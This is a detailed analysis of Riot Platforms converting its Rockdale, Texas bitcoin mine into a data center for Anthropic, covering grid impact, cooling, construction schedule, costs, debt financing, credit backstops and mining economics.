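Even if the site's maximum draw stays the same, switching 250 MW from mining to AI computing changes when the site uses power. On the tightest summer evenings, the mine would probably have been off, but Anthropic's computers will probably be on, so ERCOT would need up to 250 MW more supply than before. This is only about 0.3 percent of the record peak, but the 75 MW test does not catch it because it measures how much power a site can draw, regardless of when.

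Large groups of computers can also destabilize a grid by switching off together. When a fault makes the voltage dip, their power supplies may disconnect to prevent damage. If hundreds of megawatts of load disconnect at once, generation exceeds demand and the grid's frequency rises. *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements*, a presentation by an ERCOT engineer, reports that ERCOT saw many such events over three years (Gravois, 2026).

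New rules require large computing sites to stay connected through ordinary faults, and have been in force since 1 August 2026, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). A site that fails must investigate the cause and correct it but does not face an immediate penalty, Utility Dive reported. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026), a January draft, exempted some older sites from the frequency requirement unless they added 75 MW or more. If the final version kept that exemption, Rockdale might qualify for it. Even without an exemption, Anthropic's building may well meet the standard, since its owner has good reason to keep it running through a brief grid disturbance.

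Electricity prices could rise or fall as a result. More steady demand tends to raise wholesale prices when power is short. In 2023 *The New York Times* published a simulation in which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that bitcoin mines were raising Texans' electricity bills by nearly 5 percent, or $1.8 billion a year. Riot disputed the article. The estimate covered ten mines and is limited evidence of what happens when one of them becomes a data center.

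Transmission charges may have the opposite effect. Texas has long divided the cost of its transmission lines according to how much power customers use at the summer peaks. A mine that switches off at those times pays very little and leaves other customers to cover the difference, while a data center that keeps running pays a full share. At an illustrative $70 per kilowatt a year, a data center using 250 MW at the peaks would pay $17.5 million a year. Senate Bill 6 required the commission to review this method, so the amount could change before Anthropic moves in.

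Water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water, and a large data center can use a great deal of it. A closed loop recirculates water through sealed pipes and releases the heat through outdoor coolers, which takes far less water but usually more electricity. Les said Riot was focused on closed-loop cooling and on bringing its own water to its sites. He gave no water volumes for Anthropic's building and did not mention noise, which would come mainly from cooling fans and tests of any backup generators.

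Abbott's audit would have required information on water use and noise, including annual and peak water use and the steps taken to protect neighbors from the noise. If Rockdale is exempt, people living near the campus will have to seek that information from Riot, local permits or the commission's separate survey of data centers' water and power use.

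## What has to be built, and by when

Riot has the land and the grid connection for Anthropic's data center, but it still has to put up the building and nearly everything inside it except the computers. It gave itself 16 months from the August announcement to deliver the first 96 MW and 22 months to finish, at an estimated cost of $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion. The schedule is possible but tight, and Riot has never built a data center close to this size.

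### What carries over from the mine

Besides the land, the grid connection and the high-voltage lines, Riot has a workforce that knows the site. The mine had 250 full-time local workers in February 2025, according to Data Center Map's *Riot Platforms Rockdale*.

Anthropic has little use for the mining halls. Data Center Map lists 500 MW of air-cooled and 200 MW of immersion-cooled infrastructure at the mine. In an air-cooled hall, fans pull outside air past the machines and blow it out hot. In an immersion hall, the machines sit in tanks of a liquid that does not conduct electricity.

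Neither system suits the newest AI servers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, packs 72 of them into one cabinet, or rack. Each rack draws well over 100 kilowatts, as much as several dozen bitcoin machines. Air can't carry away that much heat from so small a space, so pumps push coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The warm coolant passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which carries it to coolers outside. A building for these racks needs pipes, pumps and heat exchangers throughout, and floors that can hold racks weighing more than a ton each.

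Riot also has to add backup power. When grid power fails, batteries carry the load for the minute or so that diesel or gas generators need to start. The generators then run until grid power returns.

A data center that handles questions from millions of people also needs high-capacity fiber, preferably along two separate routes so that a single cut doesn't disconnect it. A mine sends and receives so little data that an ordinary broadband line could serve even a large one. Riot's August announcement does not mention fiber, so it is unclear who will bring it to Rockdale.

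### What Tier 3 means

The Uptime Institute, a consultancy whose ratings the industry widely uses, sorts data centers into four tiers. A Tier I building has one path for power and cooling and no spare equipment. Tier II adds spares. A Tier III building (Riot writes "Tier 3") must be "concurrently maintainable," meaning that planned work on any part, down to the cables and pipes, doesn't stop the computers. A Tier IV building must also keep running through an unexpected failure.

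If a hall needs four cooling units, a Tier III design has at least five, so that one can be off for repair. It also has at least two separate paths for electricity. To replace a worn switchboard on the first path, technicians switch the computers to the second, isolate the old board, install a new one and switch back. If the second path fails during that work, the computers may stop.

The standard treats on-site generators, not the grid, as the dependable source of power. They must be able to carry the whole load for as long as necessary, with at least 12 hours of fuel in storage. To meet the standard fully at Rockdale, Riot would need about 250 MW of generators, or more than 80 machines at 3 MW each, plus spares.

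Riot may not need so many. Developers often use "Tier 3" loosely for buildings that Uptime has never certified, and Riot has announced a Tier 3 design without mentioning certification. Anthropic could also have accepted less backup for computers that train models, since training can resume after an interruption.

For a miner, all this would be a waste of money. At Riot's second-quarter prices, a 250 MW mine that lost power for a full day would lose about $390,000 of bitcoin but save about $216,000 on electricity, a net loss of about $174,000. Generators for the same mine would cost $250 million at an illustrative $1 million per megawatt, and would have to prevent more than 1,400 days of outages to pay for themselves.

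### From the tenant's design to the handover

On the August call, Riot Platforms said it had finalized the complete design using Anthropic's latest specifications. This matters for the schedule because a builder can't safely order cooling equipment or switchboards until it knows how much heat and power each hall must handle. But it commits the building to a design from mid-2026. The chips Anthropic installs in 2028 may need more power per rack, and any large design change now would delay the project.

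Riot chose Yates Construction, based in Mississippi, as its general contractor. Les said that Yates had worked on projects for the same tenant before, and that this experience had helped Riot estimate the price and availability of labor. It should also reduce misunderstandings about what the tenant wants.

Waiting for equipment often delays a data center. The large transformers that step down the voltage from transmission lines can take two years or more to arrive, so a developer has to order early. Riot told analysts in August that it had already begun buying equipment with long delivery times. From the transformers, power goes to switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that divide it among parts of the building and isolate faults. Riot's subsidiary ESS Metron makes low- and medium-voltage switchgear and the units that distribute power to the racks. Another subsidiary,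 E4A Solutions, is helping to develop the substation.

ESS Metron expanded its manufacturing capacity by 25 percent in 2026, and Riot says it is reserving some of that capacity for its own projects. Other customers still want the factory's output. At the end of June, Riot's engineering business had $177.1 million of unfilled orders, about 90 percent of them for data centers.

Owning ESS Metron's factory helps Riot avoid delays more than it saves money. Riot says it has saved $23.8 million on equipment since buying ESS Metron in December 2021, which is only about 1 percent of what it expects to spend on Anthropic's building. But a missing switchboard can delay a hall that is otherwise finished. Riot still depends on outside suppliers for other equipment, including chillers, batteries and generators.

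Before handing over a hall, engineers test it without the tenant's computers. They usually bring in load banks, which are large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the computers would. They then cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over, and shut down cooling units to check that the spares start. In a large building the tests can take months, and a contractor running late may be tempted to shorten them.

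After Riot delivers the first phase, Anthropic's suppliers will still have to move in the racks, connect them to the cooling loop and to one another, and test them before all 96 MW of computers are working. They can do some of this earlier if Riot hands over finished halls one at a time, but the first full month of computing is more likely to be in 2028 than in 2027.

### What the building will cost

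Riot's estimate of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt is close to the industry average. The property broker JLL forecast a global average of about $11.3 million per megawatt for data centers built in 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020. Neither figure includes the computers. Building in rural Texas should be cheaper than in most large markets, but liquid cooling and a fast schedule raise the cost.

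Riot calls its cost range "illustrative", although Les said the estimate drew on the final design, equipment prices and the contractor's knowledge of labor costs. The estimate also includes a reserve for unexpected costs, which Les called "healthy" without giving its size. A 10 percent overrun would add $210 million to $230 million, or about eight months of Anthropic's estimated first-year rent.

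The buildings themselves account for little of the cost. In October 2025, Riot budgeted $214 million, or about $1.9 million per megawatt, for the "core and shell" of two buildings at Corsicana that would house 112 MW (Riot Platforms, 2025). Core and shell means roughly the structure and basic services, without the power and cooling equipment that each tenant needs. At the same rate, the core and shell at Rockdale would cost about $365 million, or one-sixth of the total. Most of the other $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion would go on electrical equipment and cooling.

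AMD's space at Rockdale was much cheaper. Riot budgeted about $90 million for the first 25 MW and $81 million for the second, or $3.4 million per megawatt overall. One reason is that Riot started with an existing building. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) describes a 40,000-square-foot data center at the Rockdale campus as an addition to that building, with an estimated cost of $75 million. Baxtel's *AMD*, a data center directory entry, lists the building, called Building G, as one of AMD's two.

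AMD also paid separately for part of the work. Riot buys and installs AMD-specific equipment, then bills AMD for the cost plus a margin. These payments came to $50.5 million in the first half of 2026. If all of that went into the first 25 MW, the true cost was closer to $5.6 million per megawatt. Anthropic's building would still cost about twice that, which is plausible for a new structure with more spare equipment.

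### How many chips 191 MW can hold

Neither Riot nor Anthropic has disclosed which chips will go into the building or who will buy them. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so any estimate has to assume a type of chip.

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips that came out in 2025, draws up to about 140 kilowatts at full load, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the rack's other electronics. If all of the building's 191 MW went to these racks, it could power about 98,000 chips. Storage and the network between racks also need power, and setting aside 10 percent for them leaves enough for about 1,230 racks, or 88,000 chips.

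Newer chips generally draw more power. At 3 kilowatts each, only about 57,000 would fit after the same deduction, but they could well do more computing in total. The number of chips is therefore a poor measure of the computing capacity Anthropic is getting, though it is useful for estimating the cost.

At $4 million per rack, toward the upper end of prices reported for this generation, 1,230 racks would cost about $4.9 billion. JLL puts the cost of fitting out a data center with AI equipment at up to $25 million per megawatt, or up to about $4.8 billion for 191 MW. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put Nvidia's share of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $35 billion, which would mean about $6.7 billion of Nvidia equipment for 191 MW.

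A reasonable estimate for the hardware is therefore $5 billion to $7 billion, or two to three times the cost of the building. The building should also last much longer than the chips. Replacing the chips every five years would cost their owner at least $1 billion a year, about three times the estimated first-year rent.

### Whether the dates are realistic

Riot's best evidence that it can meet the schedule is its work for AMD. They announced the lease on 16 January 2026, and AMD was already operating on the site that month. Riot delivered the remaining 20 MW of the initial 25 MW in mid-May, on time and on budget. On its August call, Riot said the delivery took less than five months from signing.

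That understates how long construction took. The state record for Building G gives a start date of 1 November 2025, more than two months before the lease was announced, and a completion date of 15 May 2026. If those dates are right, the work took six and a half months. AMD's second 25 MW will take longer. AMD ordered it in April 2026, and Riot expects to deliver 10 MW in November and the other 15 MW in May 2027, about 13 months after the order.

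AMD could take more space after that. Its original ten-year lease was worth $311 million and came with an option on another 75 MW, plus a right of first refusal (Wang, 2026, *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD for $1B*). AMD has used 25 MW of that option, leaving 50 MW. Riot now says AMD has "expansion options" on a further 150 MW, but about 100 MW of this appears to be the right of first refusal, which normally lets a tenant match another company's offer. More orders from AMD would add to the work at Rockdale while Riot is building for Anthropic.

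To finish Anthropic's building on time, Riot will have to spend an average of about $100 million a month for 22 months. It spent about $14 million a month on AMD's first 25 MW, counting from November. Riot also has to deliver the second half of Anthropic's building only six months after the first, so crews must work on both halves at once.

Riot's plans for Corsicana suggest that 16 months is fast. Riot began building the two shells there in the autumn of 2025 and expected to finish them in the first quarter of 2027. It now has about the same amount of time to deliver the first 96 MW at Rockdale, including power and cooling. But Riot had less reason to hurry at Corsicana, because it had no tenant waiting.

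The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation also lists a two-story, 335,428-square-foot data center at Corsicana, with an estimated cost of $400 million. Construction is listed as running from April 2026 to May 2028, almost 25 months, which is three months longer than Riot has allowed for all the construction for Anthropic. The listed dates are only estimates, and Riot has since signed a different kind of lease for the Corsicana campus.

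The November lease at Corsicana adds another difficulty, because Riot now has two very large projects due at almost the same time. The dates for Corsicana in this table come from 品傳媒 and the others from Riot's August release:

| Due | Site and tenant | Critical IT capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Rockdale, AMD | 10 MW |
| May 2027 | Rockdale, AMD | 15 MW |
| September 2027 | Corsicana, Anthropic | 400 MW |
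| December 2027 | Rockdale, Anthropic | 96 MW |
| January 2028 | Corsicana, Anthropic | 200 MW |
| June 2028 | Rockdale, Anthropic | 95 MW |
| July 2028 | Corsicana, Anthropic | 310 MW |

At Corsicana, Riot must deliver land with power, not finished data centers, so the work is simpler per megawatt. But 品傳媒 puts the construction cost there at about $5.5 billion, and both sites will need substations, switchgear and electricians. If ESS Metron or the local labor market can't supply both sites, Riot will have to choose which project to delay. Having the same tenant at both may help, since Anthropic could tell Riot which capacity it needs first.

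Another bitcoin miner, Core Scientific, ran into delays converting its mines into data centers for the cloud company CoreWeave. It signed its first large lease with CoreWeave in June 2024 and began converting several sites, including one at Denton, Texas. In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year from at least $5.15 billion to at least $5.05 billion, and blamed a data center developer that was behind schedule. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the next month that Denton was several months late. Rain and wind had delayed concrete pouring by about 60 days, and design changes had caused further delay.

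Core Scientific did eventually build a lot of capacity. By the third quarter of 2026, a little over two years after the first CoreWeave lease, it was billing customers for 485 MW, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). That is about two and a half times the size of Anthropic's building at Rockdale. But Core Scientific spread the work over several sites, so a problem at one did not stop the others. This is only one company's record, but it suggests that Riot is more likely to deliver late than not at all.

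Riot can guard against some of what happened at Denton. It has a finished design and a contractor that knows the tenant, and it cleared the land before signing. It can't do much about the weather, and a 60-day delay would push the first delivery from December 2027 into February 2028.

Such a delay could cost the owner of the chips more than it costs Riot. If the chips last five years, half of a $5 billion order loses about $42 million in value each month, three times the monthly rent Riot would lose while the first 96 MW was late. The owner could avoid part of the loss by postponing delivery or using the chips in another building, but only if it learned of the delay early enough.

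Little public evidence of progress has appeared since August, when Riot said it was on schedule and had started ordering equipment. NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026), a summary of Riot's third-quarter results, lists construction progress as something for investors to watch but reports no milestone at Rockdale. It also reports that Riot's engineering revenue grew from $37.3 million in the second quarter to $47 million in the third, which suggests the equipment business is doing more work, though not necessarily for Anthropic.

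Riot's next test is the delivery of AMD's 10 MW, planned for November. Progress in the summer of 2027 will be a better indicator for Anthropic's own building. By then, Yates will probably need to have the first half enclosed, with the heavy electrical equipment arriving, to leave enough time for installation and testing before December.

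## Who pays for the building, and who loses if the tenant cannot pay

Riot plans to borrow 80 to 90 percent of the cost of Anthropic's building and repay the debt out of Anthropic's rent. A short-term loan covers the early work. To borrow cheaply for the long term, Riot needs a financially stronger company to promise to pay if Anthropic does not. In November, Riot was reportedly still finalizing that guarantee with a company it did not name.

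### The loan for the early work

The investment bank Morgan Stanley is providing Riot with a short-term loan of $573 million, about a quarter of the construction cost, to pay for early work until long-term debt replaces it. Riot is using the loan to order equipment with long delivery times. At the scheduled average spending of about $100 million a month, the loan would last less than six months. Construction spending usually starts slowly, so the money could last into the spring of 2027, but it would pay for only about half of the first 96 MW.

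Riot's finance chief, Jason Chung, told analysts that the loan was "fully secured by the tenant" and that the early building costs had the tenant's credit support "from day one". Both statements fit several possible arrangements. Anthropic may have guaranteed the loan, or put up cash or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on demand. Or it may have agreed to reimburse Riot's early spending if the project stops, and Riot may have pledged that right to Morgan Stanley.

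If the project collapsed in the next few months and Anthropic had guaranteed the loan, it could repay Morgan Stanley and then try to recover the money from Riot. If Anthropic had instead promised to reimburse Riot's costs, it would have to absorb the loss itself. In both cases Morgan Stanley is relying mainly on Anthropic, and it has good reason not to rely on Riot alone. Riot reported a net loss of $237 million for the second quarter of 2026, although non-cash items, including depreciation and the falling value of its bitcoin, accounted for all of it.

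Morgan Stanley expects long-term debt to replace its loan within months, so it only has to believe that Anthropic will still be able to pay in 2027. Its willingness to lend on these terms is therefore weak evidence that other lenders would trust Anthropic to keep paying for 20 years.

### Long-term debt and Riot's own money

Riot expects to borrow 80 to 90 percent of the construction cost at Rockdale, or $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion. That share is high but not unusual for this kind of project. In December 2025 Hut 8, another bitcoin miner, expected to borrow up to 85 percent of the cost of a Louisiana data center for Anthropic's use, with Google backing the rent.

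Riot will use some of the new debt to repay Morgan Stanley. If it drew the whole interim loan and then borrowed $1.9 billion, it would have about $1.3 billion left for construction.

Riot must find the remaining $210 million to $460 million itself. It expects to borrow $180 million of this against the first 25 MW it built for AMD. On the August call, Riot said it was in late-stage talks with several banks and expected to close that loan by the end of September. The loan is twice the $90 million that Riot budgeted for AMD's space, because the banks based it on the value of the finished building and its lease.

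AMD's rent may not be enough to repay the $180 million loan within the original ten-year lease. Repayment over that period would take about $23 million a year at 5 percent interest, or almost $26 million at 7 percent. Riot expects net operating income from that half of AMD's space to average about $25.5 million a year. Riot will probably have to refinance part of the loan later or count on AMD staying longer.

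Riot subtracts the $180 million AMD loan from its own contribution and estimates the rest at $30 million to $280 million. Much of Riot's "equity" in Anthropic's building would therefore also be borrowed. If the building costs $2.2 billion and lenders provide 85 percent, Riot has to contribute $330 million. After the AMD loan, only $150 million of that, or 7 percent of the building's cost, would be money Riot had not borrowed against either building.

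Riot is paying for that remainder mainly by selling bitcoin. It issued no common stock in the second quarter. At the end of June it had $1.2 billion in cash and bitcoin, but it had pledged more than half of the bitcoin and $77.5 million of the cash as security for a separate $200 million loan. That left about $800 million unpledged, which was plenty for Rockdale alone, but in November Riot signed the Corsicana lease, and it will now have to fund both projects from the same money.

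Interest will also build up before Anthropic pays any rent. If Riot borrowed $1.9 billion evenly over 18 months at 7 percent, it would owe about $100 million in interest by the end of that period. Riot's construction estimate may not include that interest.

### Why lenders want a backstop

A bank that lends against the Rockdale lease has to judge whether a company as young as Anthropic will still be paying rent in the 2040s. The same question came up in July 2026, when Anthropic signed a 20-year lease in Kentucky with TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner turned data center landlord. Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026) cautioned that the deal assumed Anthropic "will be around and much larger in 20 years".

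Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up over such a long period. A company with a 2 percent chance of failing each year has a 33 percent chance of failing at some point in 20 years. At 0.1 percent a year, the 20-year chance is 2 percent. Nobody knows the figure for Anthropic, but lenders can be far more confident about a company like Google.

US bankruptcy law also limits how much a long lease protects the landlord. A bankrupt tenant can reject its lease, and the landlord can then claim future rent only up to a cap. The cap is one year's rent or the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent.

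If Anthropic went bankrupt and rejected the Rockdale lease after five years, about $7.3 billion of rent would remain, assuming the 3 percent yearly increase estimated earlier. Riot could claim only about $900 million of that, or about $1.1 billion under some courts' reading of the legal limit. It would share whatever Anthropic had left with other creditors, so it might recover only a fraction of its claim.

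A credit backstop from a stronger company avoids much of this problem, because the cap on rent claims generally doesn't protect a guarantor that is still solvent.

Under most backstops, if the tenant misses a payment and doesn't make it up within a set period, the landlord or its lender notifies the guarantor. The guarantor then either keeps paying the rent or pays a lump sum to cover the debt. It usually wants the right to take over the space, so that it gets some use out of a building it is paying for. Because the lender can seek repayment from the guarantor, it can accept a lower interest rate and lend a larger share of the building's cost.

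### What Google has done for TeraWulf

On 4 November 2026 TeraWulf announced that Google would support the debt for the Kentucky campus that Anthropic is leasing, as the Chinese technology site 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026) reported. TeraWulf had also hired the engineering company Fluor to build the campus. The lenders need someone to finish the building as well as someone to pay the rent. The Datatech Times' *TeraWulf lands Google credit backstop for $19bn Anthropic data campus* (2026) described both agreements as part of financing and building the campus.

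Google has its own reasons to help, since it owns part of Anthropic and sells it chips and cloud computing. But its first backstop for a lease from TeraWulf, in 2025, was expensive for TeraWulf, the landlord. According to *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*, an announcement by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf, Google backed $3.2 billion of the lease obligations of the tenant, Fluidstack, which runs AI computing for others. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for about 14 percent of TeraWulf.

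At TeraWulf's market value in early November 2026, 14 percent of the company was worth about $820 million. Google's stake may have fallen below 14 percent, because TeraWulf has since issued more shares. Even so, a landlord that gives up shares for a guarantee can give up a lot of money if the company's value rises.

A later backstop seems to have cost TeraWulf less. Google backed about $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to a TeraWulf joint venture, apparently without receiving new shares or warrants, according to Blockspace's *TeraWulf inks $9.5B extension to Fluidstack deal*. Google may have benefited from the deal in other ways, or TeraWulf may have had more bargaining power by then.

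Neither of the Fluidstack backstops covered all the rent. The first, for $3.2 billion, was less than half of the $6.7 billion that TeraWulf expected from Fluidstack over ten years. The second, for $1.3 billion, was about 14 percent of a $9.5 billion contract. In October 2025 a TeraWulf subsidiary borrowed $3.2 billion, the same amount as the first backstop, to build its campus in New York State. The matching amounts suggest that Google's promise was meant to protect TeraWulf's lenders, not its shareholders.

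A similar backstop at Rockdale would cover $1.7 billion to $2.1 billion, or roughly a fifth of the $9.1 billion in rent. If Anthropic failed, Riot's lenders could recover their money, but Riot could lose most of the profit it expected from the lease.

Google's involvement did not make TeraWulf's debt cheap, either. Before TeraWulf borrowed in October 2025, rating firms were considering ratings from BB to CCC for the debt, according to Bloomberg's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025). Those ratings are below investment grade, the level cautious lenders prefer, and investors call such debt "junk". TeraWulf paid 7.75 percent interest on the notes, which are due in 2030.

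One likely reason is that if TeraWulf failed to finish the buildings, Fluidstack might never have to pay rent, and Google might not have to pay either. TeraWulf also had to repay or refinance the notes within five years, long before the rent would have covered them.

### Riot's unfinished backstop

In August Chung said he expected Riot's backstop to be finished "in the near term" and that the other side's checks were well advanced. He was confident that Riot would borrow on investment-grade terms. TeraWulf's 2025 notes give reason to doubt this, although Riot's debt could get a better rating than those notes if the guarantee covers more of the rent or begins before the building is finished.

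Three months later, the backstop was reportedly still unfinished. That delay was still shorter than the one on the Kentucky lease, where TeraWulf said in July that it expected an "investment-grade credit" to support Anthropic's rent, and Google's agreement followed about four months later. Four months from Riot's announcement would be 10 December.

Waiting may still have cost Riot money. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay above the government's borrowing rate, had reportedly widened since September. An extra half a percentage point of interest on $1.9 billion, repaid over 20 years, would cost Riot about $7 million a year.

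### What the debt would cost each year

Suppose Riot borrows $1.9 billion at 7 percent and repays it in equal yearly payments over 20 years. The yearly payment is the amount borrowed multiplied by the interest rate, divided by one minus a discount factor for the last year:

$1.9 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07^−20) = $179 million

The first year's debt payment of $179 million would consist of $133 million in interest and $46 million in principal. At Riot's forecast margin of 80 to 90 percent, the estimated first-year rent of $339 million would produce net operating income of $271 million to $305 million, or 1.5 to 1.7 times the payment. That ratio should rise, because the rent increases each year while the payment stays the same.

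The interest rate makes a large difference to what Riot keeps:

| Interest rate | Yearly payment | First-year NOI left for Riot |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | $159 million | $112–146 million |
| 7% | $179 million | $92–126 million |
| 7.75% | $190 million | $81–115 million |
| 9% | $208 million | $63–97 million |

Around these rates, each percentage point of interest costs about $14 million a year. Savings of that size over 20 years would be worth about $150 million at the start, so Riot could afford to pay a guarantor up to that much for each point the backstop took off the rate. The backstop may be worth more, because it should also let Riot borrow more.

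At 7 percent interest, if the building costs $2.2 billion, Riot would contribute $300 million of its own money and have $92 million to $126 million left after the first year's payments, a return of 31 to 42 percent before tax. Borrowing so much makes this high return possible, but also means a modest fall in NOI would take a large share of Riot's profit. If NOI came in $50 million below the low estimate, Riot would have $42 million left instead of $92 million.

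A 20-year loan is also a favorable assumption. If Riot borrowed for five years, as TeraWulf did, but made payments on a 20-year schedule, it would still owe about $1.63 billion when the loan came due and would need new lenders. At 9 percent, repaying that balance over the next 15 years would cost about $203 million a year. The rent would probably cover this, but Riot would have trouble repaying the balance if lenders had stopped financing AI data centers altogether.

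### If the building is late

Riot would bear most of the cost of a delay. At 7 percent, it would owe about $11 million a month in interest on $1.9 billion, whether or not Anthropic had moved in. If the whole building were six months late, Riot would owe about $66 million in interest and miss about $170 million in rent.

A backstop for Anthropic's rent probably wouldn't help during construction, because Anthropic would not owe any rent yet. So lenders often ask a developer to guarantee that it will finish the building and to set aside money for interest until then. If Riot gave such a guarantee, the lenders could claim against its other assets, including its bitcoin.

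Riot could recover some of the loss from its general contractor, Yates Construction, if their contract includes penalties for delay. But Riot is supplying some of the electrical equipment through its subsidiary ESS Metron. If that equipment arrived late, Yates would have a good argument for not paying.

A delay would also hurt Anthropic and the owner of the chips, but it would hurt lenders only if it lasted so long that Riot ran out of money, or if Anthropic gained a right to cancel.

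### If there is no backstop

Riot could probably still finance the building without a backstop. Chung told analysts that the company had "multiple paths to attractive long-term financing" regardless of how the talks ended. He did not name them, but Anthropic could put up a large deposit, for example, or Riot could borrow less at a higher rate.

Suppose that without a backstop, lenders would provide only 65 percent of a $2.2 billion cost and charge 9 percent interest. Riot would borrow $1.43 billion, and the smaller loan would lower its yearly payment to $157 million. But Riot would have to contribute $770 million of its own money, compared with $330 million if lenders provided 85 percent. It would earn 15 to 19 percent on that $770 million in the first year.

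That is still an attractive return, so the harder problem would be finding the $770 million. Riot could have covered it in June with its $800 million of unpledged cash and bitcoin, but would have had almost nothing left for Corsicana. Investors don't yet know whether Riot can pay for what it has signed, the subject of Insider Monkey's October article *Riot (RIOT) Signed a $9.1B Lease, but Can It Fund the Build?*

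If Riot sold new shares to fill the gap, its existing shareholders would own less of the company. In April 2026 TeraWulf sold 54.5 million new shares at $19 each, raising about $1.04 billion, partly to build the Kentucky campus. By 4 November the price had fallen to $11.70. TeraWulf would have had to sell about 89 million shares at that price to raise the same amount.

Anthropic could also lose without a backstop, because Riot might have to slow construction while it looked for money. The interim loan makes this less likely for now. If Anthropic is responsible for that loan, it has a strong reason to help Riot replace it.

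### If Anthropic stops paying

With a backstop, the guarantor would take the first large loss, because it would have to pay the rent or the debt up to the limit of its guarantee. It would then have to decide whether to use the building, find another occupant or leave it empty. If the backstop covered only the debt, Riot would lose the rent it had expected above its debt payments.

If Anthropic could not pay and no one else had guaranteed the rent, Riot would have to keep paying its lenders while it looked for another tenant. A year without a tenant would cost it $179 million in debt payments, plus the expense of maintaining the building. The processors inside would not help Riot much, because they would belong to Anthropic, a supplier or another lender, who would probably remove them.

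Riot could still pay its lenders if it had to replace Anthropic with a tenant paying much less. If running costs are about 15 percent of Anthropic's first-year rent, Riot would need about $230 million a year, or $100 per kilowatt-month, to cover those costs and the building's debt payments. Anthropic's estimated starting rent is $148 per kilowatt-month, so a new tenant could pay about a third less, though Riot would then earn nothing for itself.

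How easily Riot could find a replacement tenant would depend on why Anthropic failed. If Anthropic had lost customers to a competitor, that competitor might want the building. But if demand for AI computing had fallen everywhere, other landlords would also be trying to fill similar space. Riot would be badly exposed, because Anthropic is also the tenant at its much larger Corsicana campus.

If Riot couldn't find a tenant and the lenders took over the building, Riot would lose its own investment before the lenders lost any money. After five years of payments, the lenders would still be owed about $1.63 billion. If they could sell the building for only half of its $2.2 billion cost, they would lose about $530 million and Riot would lose its entire investment. Lenders on projects like this often agree not to pursue the parent company for the unpaid debt, so Riot's mining business might survive.

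On a 20-year schedule, the debt would fall to about $1.26 billion after ten years and $735 million after fifteen, so a failure in the 2040s would put much less of the lenders' money at risk than one in 2030.

### Whether lending against AI leases is safe

The rating agency Moody's raised a similar concern in September 2025 about the software company Oracle, which had signed about $300 billion of AI contracts and depended heavily on a few customers, especially OpenAI. In December 2025 the Bank of England warned that AI companies were relying more on debt, and that a sharp fall in their value could cause losses for lenders and threaten the wider financial system. Both warnings apply to the Rockdale building because its only tenant is an AI developer, though neither was about Rockdale itself.

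Stephen Byrd, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, takes a more favorable view. He has argued that once a bitcoin miner has built a data center and leased it to a strong tenant for many years, the building suits investors who want steady income. On Riot's August call, he congratulated the company and asked whether the interim loan would cover its near-term costs. Morgan Stanley had provided that loan, so his opinion is not entirely independent.

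Byrd's argument is more convincing for a finished building than for one under construction, and for a tenant with a strong guarantor than for Anthropic alone. If a backstop covers the whole debt until it is repaid, lenders at Rockdale don't have much reason to worry about Anthropic's prospects in 2040. Riot's shareholders still have reason to worry, because their profit depends on rent that the backstop may not cover.

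Shareholders in similar companies were already nervous in November. TeraWulf's shares fell 6.6 percent on the day it announced Google's guarantee. During trading that day, Cipher Digital was down 18 percent and IREN, another former miner building data centers, was down 9 percent. In *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*, Moadel (2026) attributed the unease to uncertainty about who would pay for construction before the tenants moved in. The guarantee makes it easier for TeraWulf to borrow, but TeraWulf's shareholders still have to provide the rest of the money, as do Riot's.

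## Why a bitcoin miner would rather be a landlord

Riot expects to earn far more by leasing its power to Anthropic than by using it to mine bitcoin. Based on second-quarter figures, the lease would earn six or seven times as much, before subtracting the cost of the building and the mining machines. But the lease requires much more money upfront, and Riot gives up most of what it would gain if bitcoin's price soared.

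### What a megawatt earns from bitcoin

Riot Platforms mined 1,587 bitcoin in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $113.7 million from them. Its direct costs, mostly electricity, were $79.2 million after curtailment credits. That left $34.5 million for the quarter, or $138 million a year at the same pace.

Riot's power bill gives a rough estimate of how many megawatts it used to earn this. The company spent $73.5 million on power for mining and received $10.1 million in credits, for a net cost of $63.4 million. At its net price of 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy about 1.76 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average load of about 807 MW over the quarter's 2,184 hours. Mining therefore earned about $171,000 a year per megawatt. This is an average for Riot's mines in Texas and Kentucky, so the figure for Rockdale may be higher or lower.

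The $171,000 doesn't include the cost of the machines, which Riot depreciates over three years. Depreciation came to $64.6 million in the quarter. With depreciation included, Riot spent an average of $90,631 to mine a bitcoin worth $71,667, losing about $19,000 per coin, or $149,000 a year per megawatt.

Riot has already paid for its current machines, so it makes sense that it ignores depreciation when deciding whether to keep them running. But it has to consider the price of new ones. Judging by its depreciation figures, Riot paid about $960,000 for enough machines to use one megawatt. At the second quarter's rate, they would earn back only about $510,000 in three years. Machines can last longer than three years, and newer ones do more work with the same power, but Riot would need a higher bitcoin price to justify buying many more.

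### What the same power should earn from rent

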